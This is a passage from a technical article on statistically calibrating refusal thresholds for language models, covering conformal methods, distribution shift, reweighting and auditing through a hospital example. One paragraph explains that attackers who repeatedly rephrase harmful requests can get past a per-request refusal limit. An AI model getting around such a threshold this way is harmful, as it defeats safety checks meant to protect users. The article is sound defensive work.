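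| Images, 10 possible labels | 95% | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Images, 10 possible labels | 90% | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Relations between names in text, 10 possible labels | 95% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Relations between names in text, 10 possible labels | 90% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

For a 95% coverage target, the ordinary method needs 19 examples per class, so with 16 it always returned all ten labels. Borrowing made the label sets usable, and their average coverage still met the target. At 90%, where 16 examples are enough, borrowing helped less.

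The guarantee requires the new task to be exchangeable with the others, as if someone had picked it at random from the same pool. A children's hospital joining a group of general hospitals would not qualify. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over tasks, so an individual hospital can exceed 10%. A stricter version adds a failure allowance, which covers bad luck in sampling the other hospitals' cases but not the chance that the new hospital is unusual.

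Fisch and colleagues mention two proposals for handling small calibration sets without outside data. One interpolates between the calibration scores, and the other changes how the $p$-value is defined. Neither has a finite-sample guarantee.

### Synthetic and machine-labelled cases

The hospital could instead ask a language model to write several hundred wrong answers about medicines and set the threshold from their scores. Sampling error would be small, but the guarantee would apply only to invented mistakes. The hospital can then check the threshold against its 15 real bad cases. If the threshold let through 25% of real bad cases, all 15 would score below it in only 1.3% of draws, so the hospital would almost certainly notice that the synthetic cases were badly unrealistic. If it let through 15%, all 15 would score below it in 8.7% of draws, so passing the check can't certify a 10% limit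 with 95% confidence.

Synthetic-powered predictive inference, a method from 2025, combines the two sources by matching the real scores to the synthetic ones by rank. This can make better use of both, but the group of bad cases at the top of the scale remains a problem, because the language model may never generate that kind of mistake and a sample of 15 real cases will often lack it too.

A second model can also label real questions, with the pharmacist's labels correcting its bias. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For any rate, let $M$ be 1 if the model's label counts towards it and 0 otherwise, and let $L$ be the same for the pharmacist's label. With $N$ questions labelled by the model alone and $n$ labelled by both, the estimate is

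$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}M_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(L_i-M_i).$$

The second term is the correction. It varies little if the model and the pharmacist usually agree, so the estimate can be much more precise than one from the pharmacist's labels alone. For example, the hospital's estimate that 25% of its questions are bad has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points. If a model labelled many thousands of other questions and disagreed with the pharmacist on only two of the sixty, once in each direction, the standard error would fall to about 2.4 points. This assumes that the sixty questions are a random sample from the same traffic as the thousands. The model's labels don't have to be accurate, though poor ones add little precision.

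The method helps much less with the rare errors that a refusal threshold is supposed to limit. Suppose the threshold is fixed in advance and the pharmacist finds no wrong answers above it among the sixty cases. The joint error is then at most 4.9%, with 95% confidence. Now suppose a model checks thousands more questions, finds a joint error of 1%, and agrees with the pharmacist on all sixty. The model could still be missing errors in up to 4.9% of cases, so adding the two figures gives a limit of 5.9%, which is worse than the limit from the pharmacist's labels alone.

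Some versions replace this exact limit with a normal approximation, which is dangerous here. If the model and the pharmacist agree on all sixty labels, the estimated standard error of the correction is zero, and the program reports a joint error of almost exactly 1%, even though the true error could be several times as high.

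## Which changes in deployment break the guarantee

Every guarantee described so far applies to future cases from the same source as the calibration cases. That source can change after deployment, and each error rate is sensitive to different changes.

| Change after calibration, with all else equal | Type I error | False refusal rate | Joint error | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases become more common | Limit holds | Limit holds | Can fail | Can fail |
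| Good cases score lower | Limit holds | Can fail | Limit holds | Can fail |
| Bad cases score higher | Can fail | Limit holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| The mix of questions changes | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

### When bad cases become more common

Label shift is a change in the proportions of the classes while the cases within each class stay the same. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of a pandemic, which can make a disease more common without changing its symptoms. For a refusal threshold, label shift would occur if attackers sent twice as many harmful requests of the same kinds as before.

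Let $\pi$ be the share of bad cases, $R$ the type I error and $A$ the share of good cases that the system answers. Then

$$\text{selective error}=\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)A}.$$

Label shift changes only $\pi$. With a type I error of 10% and 85% of good cases answered, the rates are:

| Share of bad cases | Type I error | Joint error | Selective error | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 81% |
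| 20% | 10% | 2% | 2.9% | 70% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 10.5% | 48% |
| 80% | 10% | 8% | 32% | 25% |

The hospital's 18.1% limit on the type I error would still hold after any such change, but the change might invalidate its 11.3% limit on the selective error, which was calculated from 25 answers, all of them correct.

Conformal methods behave the same way. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) calibrated on 2,000 images, 60% of them of dogs, and tested on batches of two birds and three cats. Calibrating on all the images together could miss the coverage target by a wide margin, but calibrating each class separately met it. The two-threshold method from Rava and Gang also keeps its guarantee under label shift, because each of its limits applies within one true class.

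Pure label shift is probably uncommon when a bad case is a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers usually rises because something else has changed, such as the questions getting harder, and wrong answers to harder questions may have a different distribution of scores.

### When the questions change

Covariate shift means the system receives different inputs, but any given input is as likely to be bad as before. This can break every limit, including the one on type I error.

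Suppose 10% of the model's answers about common adult medicines are bad, and 5% of those bad answers score above the threshold. For children's doses, 40% of the answers are bad, and 40% of those score above the threshold. If one question in ten is about a child, the type I error is 15.8%, which meets a 20% target. If the hospital then opens the system to the children's ward and half of the questions are about children, the type I error rises to 33%. If the system answers 60% of the good cases of both kinds, the selective error rises from 3.8% to 15.5%. Both errors rise because the model receives more of the questions on which its score is misleading, even though it performs as well as before on each kind of question.

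A limit on the selective error could still hold under covariate shift if the score were an accurate probability of a right answer for every kind of question. At most 10% of the answers scoring above 0.9 would then be wrong, whatever the mix of questions. But sixty labels are too few to establish that a score is that accurate.

### When the same cases get different scores

Bad cases can start to score higher even if the questions stay the same. For example, a new version of the model might make more convincing mistakes. Changes that engineers consider routine can have the same effect.

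*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models at different quantization and temperature settings. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely output. In one test on multiple-choice questions, every model ran with strong quantization and a temperature of 0.5, and the coverage target was 90%. Coverage averaged 90.2% when the calibration used the same settings. When it used any of 11 other combinations, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% in the worst case. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout.

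Lowering the temperature raises the probability that a model gives its most likely answer, even when that answer is wrong. A confidence threshold set at a temperature of 1 will therefore let through more wrong answers at 0.5. The effect of a mismatch between calibration and deployment settings is hard to predict in general. Some mismatches in the experiments did little harm, and others made the predictions more cautious than necessary. An operator who knows which settings might be used can calibrate under each one and keep the strictest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this preserves the average guarantee for each of those settings.

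### How much the type I error can rise

The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. Let $P$ be the distribution of bad cases' scores during calibration and $Q$ the distribution in deployment. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of scores $B$:

$$d=\sup_{B}|P(B)-Q(B)|.$$

One possible choice of $B$ is the set of all scores above the threshold $t$. The type I error at that threshold therefore satisfies

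$$R_{\text{new}}(t)\le R_{\text{old}}(t)+d.$$

If the distance is at most 5%, the hospital's 18.1% limit rises to 23.1%, still with 95% confidence. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) derives the corresponding bound for the average guarantee. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version in which each calibration case can come from a different distribution, as when a log covers a year of gradual change.

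Barber and colleagues also show why it is better to measure the distance between scores than between the cases themselves. Questions from a children's ward and an adult ward may be far apart because they share little vocabulary. The distance between their scores is never larger and may be much smaller, because many of the differences don't affect the score.

The selective error is more sensitive. If $d$ is the distance between the old and new joint distributions of scores and labels, the selective error can rise by up to $d$ divided by the old answer rate. At the hospital's answer rate of 42%, a distance of 5% could add 12 percentage points. The worst case occurs when the shift replaces good answers above the threshold with bad ones.

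An operator can sometimes put an upper limit on the distance by reasoning about what changed. If a new kind of mistake makes up at most 5% of bad cases and the rest score as before, the distance is at most 5%, however high the new mistakes score. For continuous scores, *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) proves that data can't provide a useful upper limit without further assumptions. Any method whose 95% upper limit is valid for all distributions must return 100% at least 95% of the time, even when the two distributions are identical. This is because two samples of continuous scores, however large, have no values in common, so they can't rule out that the distributions never overlap. Samples can still provide evidence that two distributions differ.

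A threshold rule only uses sets of the form "all scores above $t$", so the total variation distance can be replaced by the Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest difference in probability over those sets. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) relates this distance to the loss of coverage. Samples can estimate it reliably, as *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) explains, but a few dozen cases give a very rough estimate. Suppose the hospital had 15 old and 15 new bad cases with exactly matching scores. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality would still allow, at 95% confidence, a rise of 70 percentage points in the type I error at some threshold. With 1,000 of each, it would allow a rise of about 9 points.

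If the hospital has 15 new bad cases, it can set the threshold from those cases alone, without using the distance. This gives an 18.1% limit under the new conditions. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) combines old and new labelled cases, but it allows the type I error to exceed its limit by a margin that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ new bad cases. With 15 cases, $1/\sqrt n$ is 26%, so the margin could be larger than the hospital's 20% target.

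Unlabelled cases are easier to collect, but they can't show whether the threshold is still safe. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that even unlimited unlabelled cases from the new conditions don't reveal the right threshold unless the operator assumes something about how the new conditions relate to the old. Suppose a third of the hospital's questions now come from the children's ward, and most of them score above the threshold. The threshold is still safe if the model answers them correctly, but if it answers them wrongly, the system is letting through most of the ward's bad cases. The questions and scores are the same in both situations, so the operator can't tell which one holds until a pharmacist checks some of the answers.

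### When one threshold covers easy and hard cases

In the covariate shift example, the system let through 40% of the bad answers about children even before the ward opened. This didn't show in the 15.8% average because few of the questions were about children. A single threshold can be too loose for hard prompts and needlessly strict for easy ones, as Ye, Pan and Li point out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*.

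In an extreme example, Han and colleagues used pictures of 65 kinds of object, calibrating on clip art and testing on real images with a 90% coverage target. Overall coverage was 98.1%, but coverage for one kind of object was only 19.2%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind raised the lowest coverage to 86.4%. In another test, they moved a system for recognising human actions to a different data set, and coverage of the worst class was close to zero with or without separate thresholds. Separate thresholds remove the effect of mixing groups together, but they don't help if the cases within a group also change.

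In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied a single threshold with a 10% limit on selective error. When the mix of groups in the test data changed moderately, selective error exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set separate thresholds for groups defined by subject and difficulty, and divided δ among them. On one set of science questions, two of the three models tested had no violations in 500 trials, but the answer rate fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of those two models answered no questions.

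Separate thresholds also need far more labels. If all groups must meet their limits at once with 95% confidence, splitting the 5% failure allowance equally among them raises the minimum number of bad cases each group needs.

| Groups | Bad cases per group, 20% target | Total | Bad cases per group, 10% target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 29 | 29 |
| 2 | 17 | 34 | 36 | 72 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 42 | 168 |
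| 10 | 24 | 240 | 51 | 510 |

For four wards and a 20% target, the pharmacist would need about 80 hours of labelling instead of 14, and more if bad cases were rare on one of the wards. Han and colleagues divide δ slightly more cautiously. For 60 classes and a 10% target, they need 74 labelled cases per class, or 4,440 in total.

With small groups, separate thresholds can even widen the coverage gaps between groups. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, Rafe and Das (2026) predicted Americans' attitudes to AI for 12 groups defined by race and education, using the average guarantee with a 90% target. For the best predictor, a single threshold gave 90.5% coverage overall, but average coverage by group ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%. In a typical split of the data, the best and worst groups were 13.5 percentage points apart, partly because of random variation in small test groups.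 Separate thresholds increased that gap to 14.7 points. The thresholds were least stable in groups with fewer than 50 calibration cases, and the smallest group had 32. The hospital has 15 bad cases in total, so it can't set separate thresholds for even two wards.

### Moving a threshold to a new task

Balaji tested several kinds of shift at once by applying the scores and thresholds from the earlier experiments on grade-school mathematics, unchanged, to the same models' answers on other benchmarks. In those earlier experiments, the lenient target equalled each model's own error rate. The new benchmarks covered science, common sense, logic and yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, giving 72 combinations of model, benchmark and score.

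In 45 combinations, the model's overall error rate on the new task was above the target. The selective error exceeded the target in 40 of these, by up to 28 percentage points. In the 27 combinations where the overall error rate was below the target, the selective error never exceeded it.

The thresholds contributed little to those 27 successes. In the median combination, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the model's error rate when answering everything. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, met its 16% target because the science questions were easy. It got 7% of them wrong overall and 6% wrong among the answers accepted with the probe.

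The largest failure came from OLMo-3-7B on logic problems. The model got 63% of the problems wrong, and 62% of the answers accepted with the probe were wrong, against a target of 34%. A higher share of wrong answers can't fully explain this, because Balaji's figures imply that the system also accepted more of them, about 34% in logic compared with about 23% in mathematics, averaged over all calibration draws. A limit on the type I error could therefore have failed as well. The 72 results are not independent, since they come from only seven models, but the pattern is clear enough that an operator should not move a threshold to a harder task without new labels.

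### When someone selects for high scores

Many systems generate several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-$n$. This changes the distribution of scores even if the questions and the model stay the same. Suppose each wrong answer has a 10% chance of scoring above the threshold. If the model writes 32 wrong answers to a question and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

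$$1-0.9^{32}\approx 97\%.$$

Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the real figure is usually lower. But selection favours wrong answers that the score overrates, and calibrating the threshold on ordinary answers doesn't correct for this.

Balaji measured the effect with two models and new grade-school problems. Balaji set the thresholds using 74 and 122 problems with one ordinary answer each, then applied them to other problems, taking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers per problem. The table gives the selective error as a multiple of the target, counting only calibration draws that produced a certificate.

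| Model and score | Draws with a certificate | One answer | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

With the probe on Qwen3-4B, the system met its 10% error target when the model wrote one answer, but about 15% of accepted answers were wrong when it chose the best of 32. Accuracy peaked when it chose between two answers, then fell by about three percentage points with more answers. Only the probe on Qwen3.5-4B ranked answers well enough for selection to keep improving accuracy, and with that probe the error stayed below the target.

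An operator who looked only at the overall failure rate would have missed the problem. The observed error exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all calibration draws, below the δ of 10%. The overall rate counts draws without a certificate as successes, so with the probe on Qwen3-4B it could not have exceeded 4.5% even if every certificate had failed.

The operator can restore the guarantee by selecting the calibration answers in the same way, so that each labelled case is also the best of 32. In Balaji's experiment, the mean answer rate then fell to 0.5% or less for three of the four pairings in the table. For the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, it rose from 9% with one answer to 22% with the best of 32, because selection had reduced the model's errors.

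People who rewrite a harmful request until the system answers it are also selecting for high scores. If each version independently had a 10% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten versions would have a 65% chance of getting an answer. A 10% limit on the type I error applies to each request, so it doesn't limit how many attackers eventually get an answer. The limit on each request can fail too, because attackers learn which wordings work and use them more often. The operator can reproduce best-of-32 selection during calibration, but it can't reproduce this selection because it doesn't know how attackers will choose their next wording.

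## Correcting the threshold for a change in the cases

If the mix of questions changes, the safest remedy is to label new ones. An operator who knows how the mix has changed can instead reuse the old labels by weighting them. Suppose ten of the hospital's sixty labelled questions are about children, and the hospital moves the system to a ward where five in six questions are about children. If the questions of each kind are otherwise unchanged, the hospital can give each labelled children's question a weight of five and each adult question a weight of one fifth, because children's questions are now five times as common as before and adult questions a fifth as common.

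### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into an average guarantee. They give a case with input $x$ the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{P(x\text{ in deployment})}{P(x\text{ in calibration})}.$$

The method assumes covariate shift, so any given question is as likely to be bad as before. The same weights therefore describe how the mix of bad cases has changed, apart from a constant factor that cancels below. This lets the hospital limit the type I error by weighting only its 15 bad cases.

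Imagine that someone shuffles those 15 cases together with one new bad case from the ward. Without a shift, each of the 16 is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, each case's chance of being the new one is proportional to its weight, so it is 25 times as high for a children's question as for an adult one. The ordinary conformal rule counts the bad cases above the threshold and adds one for the new case. The weighted rule adds up weights instead, and takes the lowest threshold $t$ for which

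$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}+\sum_{i:\,S_i>t}w_i}{w_{\text{new}}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i}\le\alpha.$$

The formula includes the new case's own weight, so different questions can have different thresholds. Suppose the target is 20% and five of the 15 bad cases are about children, which makes the total weight 27. Suppose also that the highest-scoring bad case is about a child and the second-highest is about an adult. A new children's question has a weight of 5, which brings the total to 32 and makes up 15.6% of it. Letting the highest-scoring bad case through would raise the share to 31%, so the threshold has to be the highest bad score. A new adult question has a weight of only 0.2, so its threshold can be the third-highest bad score, where the share is 5.4/27.2, or 19.9%.

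The new case's weight also protects against a calibration set that lacks relevant cases. If all 15 bad cases had been about adults, their total weight would be 3, and a new children's question would make up 5/8 of the combined weight. The system would refuse every children's question, because the hospital would have no evidence about wrong answers to them.

The guarantee requires the true weights. The hospital can approximate them here because it needs only the share of children's questions before and after the move. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one hospital tells another only what fraction of its patients have a sensitive attribute. That fraction is enough to calculate the weights if patients with the attribute are otherwise alike at both hospitals, and patients without it are too.

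### What weighting costs

Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few cases. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the hospital's sixty cases this is

$$\frac{(10\times5+50\times0.2)^2}{10\times25+50\times0.04}=\frac{3600}{252}\approx14.$$

The sixty labels are worth about 14 from the new ward. The 15 bad cases are worth about six.

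Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with a 90% coverage target and 5,000 random splits of the data. They created a shift by resampling the test cases with known weights. Unweighted conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average, and weighted conformal prediction covered 90.8%. The weighted method's coverage varied more from split to split than the unweighted method's did without a shift. The variation was nearly the same when they ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only $n_{\text{eff}}$ calibration cases.

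Tibshirani and colleagues call the formula a heuristic, and its result can't be used as a count of real cases in the tolerance-limit calculation. It can also be badly misleading. If none of the sixty questions had been about children, every weight would be 0.2 and the formula would give an effective sample size of 60, even though the sample would contain no examples of five-sixths of the new traffic.

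### A high-confidence version

In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) obtain a high-confidence guarantee by rejection sampling. They keep each calibration case with probability $w_i/b$, where $b$ is the largest possible weight, and discard the rest. The remaining cases are independent draws from the deployment distribution, so the operator can apply the usual binomial calculation to them.

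With $b=5$, the hospital keeps all ten children's cases and each adult case with a probability of 4%, so it keeps 12 of the 60 cases on average. In general, it keeps an average of $n/b$ out of $n$ cases. Of the 15 bad cases, it keeps the five about children and usually at most one of the others. A 20% target requires at least 14 bad cases, so the system has to refuse everything. With five bad cases, a threshold at the highest score supports a limit of only 45% at 95% confidence.

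To keep 14 bad cases on average, the hospital would need about 96 more labels from the old mix of questions, which would take the pharmacist 24 hours. Labelling questions from the new ward would be much quicker. In the sample, half of the children's questions and a fifth of the adults' questions were bad. If those rates hold, 45% of the ward's questions are bad, and 31 labels would yield 14 bad cases on average. Labelling them would take about eight hours and require no weights.

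The random selection is part of the procedure that δ covers, so the hospital may run it only once. If the hospital repeated the selection until it liked the threshold, the guarantee would no longer hold.

Nie and colleagues extend FactTest, their hallucination test, by applying rejection sampling to the bad cases only. They then choose the rank with the same $v(k)$ as before. Their proof assumes that the operator knows the weights and an upper bound on them.

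### When the weights are only estimates

Most changes are harder to describe than a move to a children's ward, so the operator has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to distinguish deployment questions from calibration questions. If the training set has equal numbers of each, and the classifier gives a question probability $\eta$ of coming from deployment, that question's estimated weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$. This takes no labels, so the hospital could use thousands of old and new questions.

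Small errors in $\eta$ can cause large errors in the weight. A probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 19, and 0.99 gives 99. *KMM-CP* (2026) warns that such weights can vary widely when the calibration and deployment cases overlap little. It instead uses kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the reweighted calibration cases resemble the deployment cases on average across many features.

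In the wing-noise test, Tibshirani and colleagues also tried weights estimated by two kinds of classifier, and average coverage was 91.0% with each. But the data had only five features, and the shift had the same mathematical form as one of the classifiers. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which implies an infinite weight, so they capped its probabilities at 0.99.

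Weights estimated from separate data still give a valid average guarantee for the population those weights describe. If the real bad cases are a total variation distance $d$ from that population, the mean type I error can exceed the target by up to $d$. Suppose the hospital expects half of the ward's questions to be about children, but the true share is five-sixths. At the error rates above, children's questions would make up 71% of the bad cases it plans for and 93% of those it meets. The distance is 21 percentage points, so with a 20% target the mean type I error could reach 41%.

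Park and colleagues account for this uncertainty by calculating an interval for each weight. They group the cases into ten bins by the classifier's output and put confidence limits on each bin's share of the old and new data, assuming the distributions are smooth within each bin. For each candidate threshold, they take the worst case, giving every mistake its highest plausible weight and every correct decision its lowest. The allowed chances of failure add up, so allowing 2.5% for the weights and 2.5% for the calibration sample gives an overall confidence of 95%.

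They tested the method on image classifiers under nine shifts, with an error target of 10%. Weighted conformal prediction with estimated weights had an average error above the target on these five.

| Images in deployment | Error, ignoring the shift | Error, weighted conformal | Error, rejection sampling with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 14.2% | 11.6% | 7.8% |
| Paintings | 15.9% | 11.3% | 7.6% |
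| Clip art | 10.5% | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Infographics | 36.3% | 11.4% | 7.8% |
| Photographs with synthetic distortions | 12.7% | 11.1% | 6.1% |

Weighting removed most of the excess error for infographics, but some remained because the weights were inaccurate. The intervals brought the error below 10% on all nine shifts but made the prediction sets larger. For infographics, the average set contained 216 of the 345 possible labels. When Park and colleagues treated the estimated weights as exact in rejection sampling, the method returned every label on two shifts, which is equivalent to refusing everything. One badly overestimated weight can cause this, because it raises $b$ and so lowers every other case's chance of being kept. These tests used 20,000 or 50,000 labelled images for calibration, so a hospital with sixty cases should expect much wider margins.

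*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) instead corrects the measured error for mistakes in the weights. It splits the labelled data in half and relies on a normal approximation, so it does not suit a few dozen cases either. The problem is simpler if only the class proportions have changed. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) also uses rejection sampling with intervals, but needs only one weight per class. A limit on type I error needs no correction for this kind of change.

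Nie and colleagues tested their correction on factual questions from different domains than the calibration questions. They used 1,000 of the new questions to estimate the weights with a classifier, and about 11,000 others for the test. The type I error stayed within its limit, and the answers given were more accurate than those of models trained to refuse.

This result is encouraging, but their proof doesn't cover it, because they estimated the weights and set the upper bound at the 90th percentile of the estimates. A cap like this excludes extreme estimates, but it can also remove the correction entirely. Suppose one kind of question makes up 5% of the calibration cases and half of the deployment cases. Its true weight is 10, and the weight of everything else is about 0.53. The 90th percentile of the calibration cases' weights is then 0.53, so rejection sampling keeps every case and the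 threshold is the same as with no correction. An operator who caps the weights should check which cases the cap affects.

### Weights that follow a changing stream

A single set of weights goes out of date if the questions keep changing. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) updates the weights after each new prompt. The system splits a language model's response into claims and removes those with low scores. The target is that at most 10% of responses still contain a false claim.

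*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to a smaller model's claims. The share of responses without false claims sometimes fell below the target, which is why such filters need a correction. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also adapts conformal methods to this kind of change.

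CoFact recalculates the weighted conformal threshold for every prompt. It estimates the weights with several logistic models, restarting some after a few prompts and others after hundreds. It then averages the models, giving more influence to those that have recently done well. Unlike most methods that update a threshold online, it doesn't need labels for the new responses.

The theory assumes covariate shift, true weights that are bounded and have the logistic form, and estimated weights that don't collapse towards zero. Let $T$ be the number of prompts, $n$ the number of calibration cases and $V$ the total amount by which the inputs change from one prompt to the next. With high probability, the gap between the error rate averaged over all $T$ prompts and the target is at most of the order of

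$$\max\left\{\left(\frac{V}{T}\right)^{2/3},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right\}+\frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. If the inputs keep changing at a constant rate, $V/T$ doesn't shrink, so neither does the bound. With sixty calibration cases, the last term alone is 13 percentage points, which is more than the 10% target. The bound also applies to an average over time, so good months can hide a bad one.

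Hu and colleagues tested the method on long answers to medical questions, using 2,000 prompts and four simulated patterns of change. They aimed for 90% of responses to contain no false claims.

| Method | Responses without false claims | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 81–83% | 91% |
| Conformal with guarantees for groups | 94–95% | 36–40% |
| Fixed weights, estimated from all test prompts | 85–86% | 85–86% |
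| CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% |

On short biographies the shift did less harm. Ordinary conformal prediction reached about 88% and CoFact just under 90%.

In another test on the medical questions, the shift stayed constant. Fixed weights reached 85.9% and CoFact 90.4%. Hu and colleagues created the shift by resampling, which guaranteed that it was a covariate shift, so the true weights would have given at least 90% on average. The shortfall of about four points must come from errors in the fixed weights, even though they were estimated from every test prompt.

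They also used 1,450 prompts from real users, calibrating on the earlier half and testing on the later. CoFact fell short of the target for the first 50 prompts and came close only after about 150. A hospital that opened a new ward would have to expect a similar delay. It could send the early questions to the pharmacist instead and use the pharmacist's labels to help recalibrate the system.

### Allowing a margin instead

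If the operator can't estimate weights but expects the change to be small, it can calibrate to a stricter target. If the total variation distance between the old and new bad cases is at most $d$, calibrating to $\alpha-d$ keeps the new type I error within α. The table shows the effect of the stricter target for a 20% limit, with δ at 5% for the high-confidence guarantee.

| Shift allowed for | Target used in calibration | Bad cases needed, high-confidence guarantee | Bad cases needed, average guarantee |
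|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14 | 4 |
| 5 points | 15% | 19 | 6 |
| 10 points | 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 15 points | 5% | 59 | 19 |

Allowing for a shift of 10 points raises the minimum from 14 bad cases to 29. The hospital's 15 bad cases support a limit of 18.1%, so it can allow for a shift of only 1.9 points.

A margin covers changes that weights on the questions can't correct, such as a new version of the model, but it can't cover a large change. When the hospital moves to the children's ward, the share of bad cases that are about children rises from 33% to 93%. That is a distance of at least 59 points, far more than any margin within a 20% limit.

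The operator can also assume a limit on how much more common any kind of bad case will become. If no kind becomes more than twice as common among the bad cases, the type I error at most doubles. A 20% limit then requires calibrating to 10%, again with at least 29 bad cases. This allows for bigger changes in the mix than a 10-point margin does, but not for mistakes of a new kind, however rare. Park and colleagues tested the same idea on their image classifiers, dividing the target by the largest estimated weight. The error stayed below 10% throughout, but the sets were very large, averaging 142 labels for sketches, compared with 40 for rejection sampling with intervals. Park and colleagues also cite a method by Cauchois and colleagues that protects against every shift up to a chosen size, measured by an f-divergence (a family of distances that includes total variation).

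### Giving older cases less weight

Sometimes the operator knows only that recent cases resemble future ones more than old cases do. Barber and colleagues let the operator choose weights between 0 and 1 in advance, for example by halving them for each month of age. The new case has a weight of 1, and the threshold comes from the same weighted formula. This requires neither covariate shift nor an estimate of how the inputs have changed. In return, the guarantee loosens with the amount of drift. For independent cases, if $d_i$ is the distance between the distributions of calibration case $i$ and the new case, then

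$$E[R]\le\alpha+2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose five of the hospital's bad cases come from each of the last three months, and the distances are 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, starting with the latest month. With equal weights, drift could raise the 20% limit by as much as 7.5 points. Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 reduce that to 5.6 points, but the effective sample size falls from 15 to about 12. With equal weights, the system can also let through any two of the 15 bad cases, while with the new weights it can't let through even one from the latest month. With so few cases, an operator should probably discount old ones only with good reason to expect substantial drift.

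## Checking and resetting the threshold after deployment

The hospital needs labels from after the launch to find out whether its threshold still works, but the labels it gets without extra effort are misleading. A pharmacist answers each question the system refuses and can also judge whether the model's reply would have been right. Usually nobody checks the answers the system does give, so a wrong one stays hidden unless a nurse notices it.

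*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the reverse situation in bail decisions, where a judge learns whether a defendant would reoffend only by releasing them. The hospital learns only about the cases its system held back. Recalibrating on those cases would be dangerous because none of them scores above the current threshold, so each recalibration could lower the threshold but never raise it.

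The hospital can estimate the type I error, the share of bad cases that the system answers, by auditing a random sample of the answers. Suppose the system receives 1,000 questions in a month, answers 420 and refuses 580, and the pharmacist finds that 240 of the refused cases are bad. The pharmacist also checks a random tenth of the answers, 42 in all, and finds one bad. Each audited answer represents ten, so the hospital estimates that the system answered ten bad cases, which makes the type I error 10 out of 250, or 4%. This estimate is rough because one error in 42 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a selective error (the share of answers that are bad) as high as 10.8%, or about 45 bad answers. The type I error could then be 16%, which is still within the hospital's 20% target.

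Audits can sample some answers at a higher rate than others. The hospital could check half of the answers that score just above the threshold and a twentieth of the rest, as long as it counts each error twice in the first group and twenty times in the second. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses this approach to focus audits on the cases that matter most for an estimate, and finds that it saves little auditing when the cases are much alike.

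### Auditing a frozen threshold

Zwart calls the basic design calibrate-and-audit. The operator sets the threshold on the calibration set, freezes it, and labels a separate random sample to measure its error rates. On the calibration set, the measured type I error would be zero whatever the true rate was, because the hospital put its threshold at the highest bad score. In a separate sample the counts are binomial, so the Clopper–Pearson limits apply exactly.

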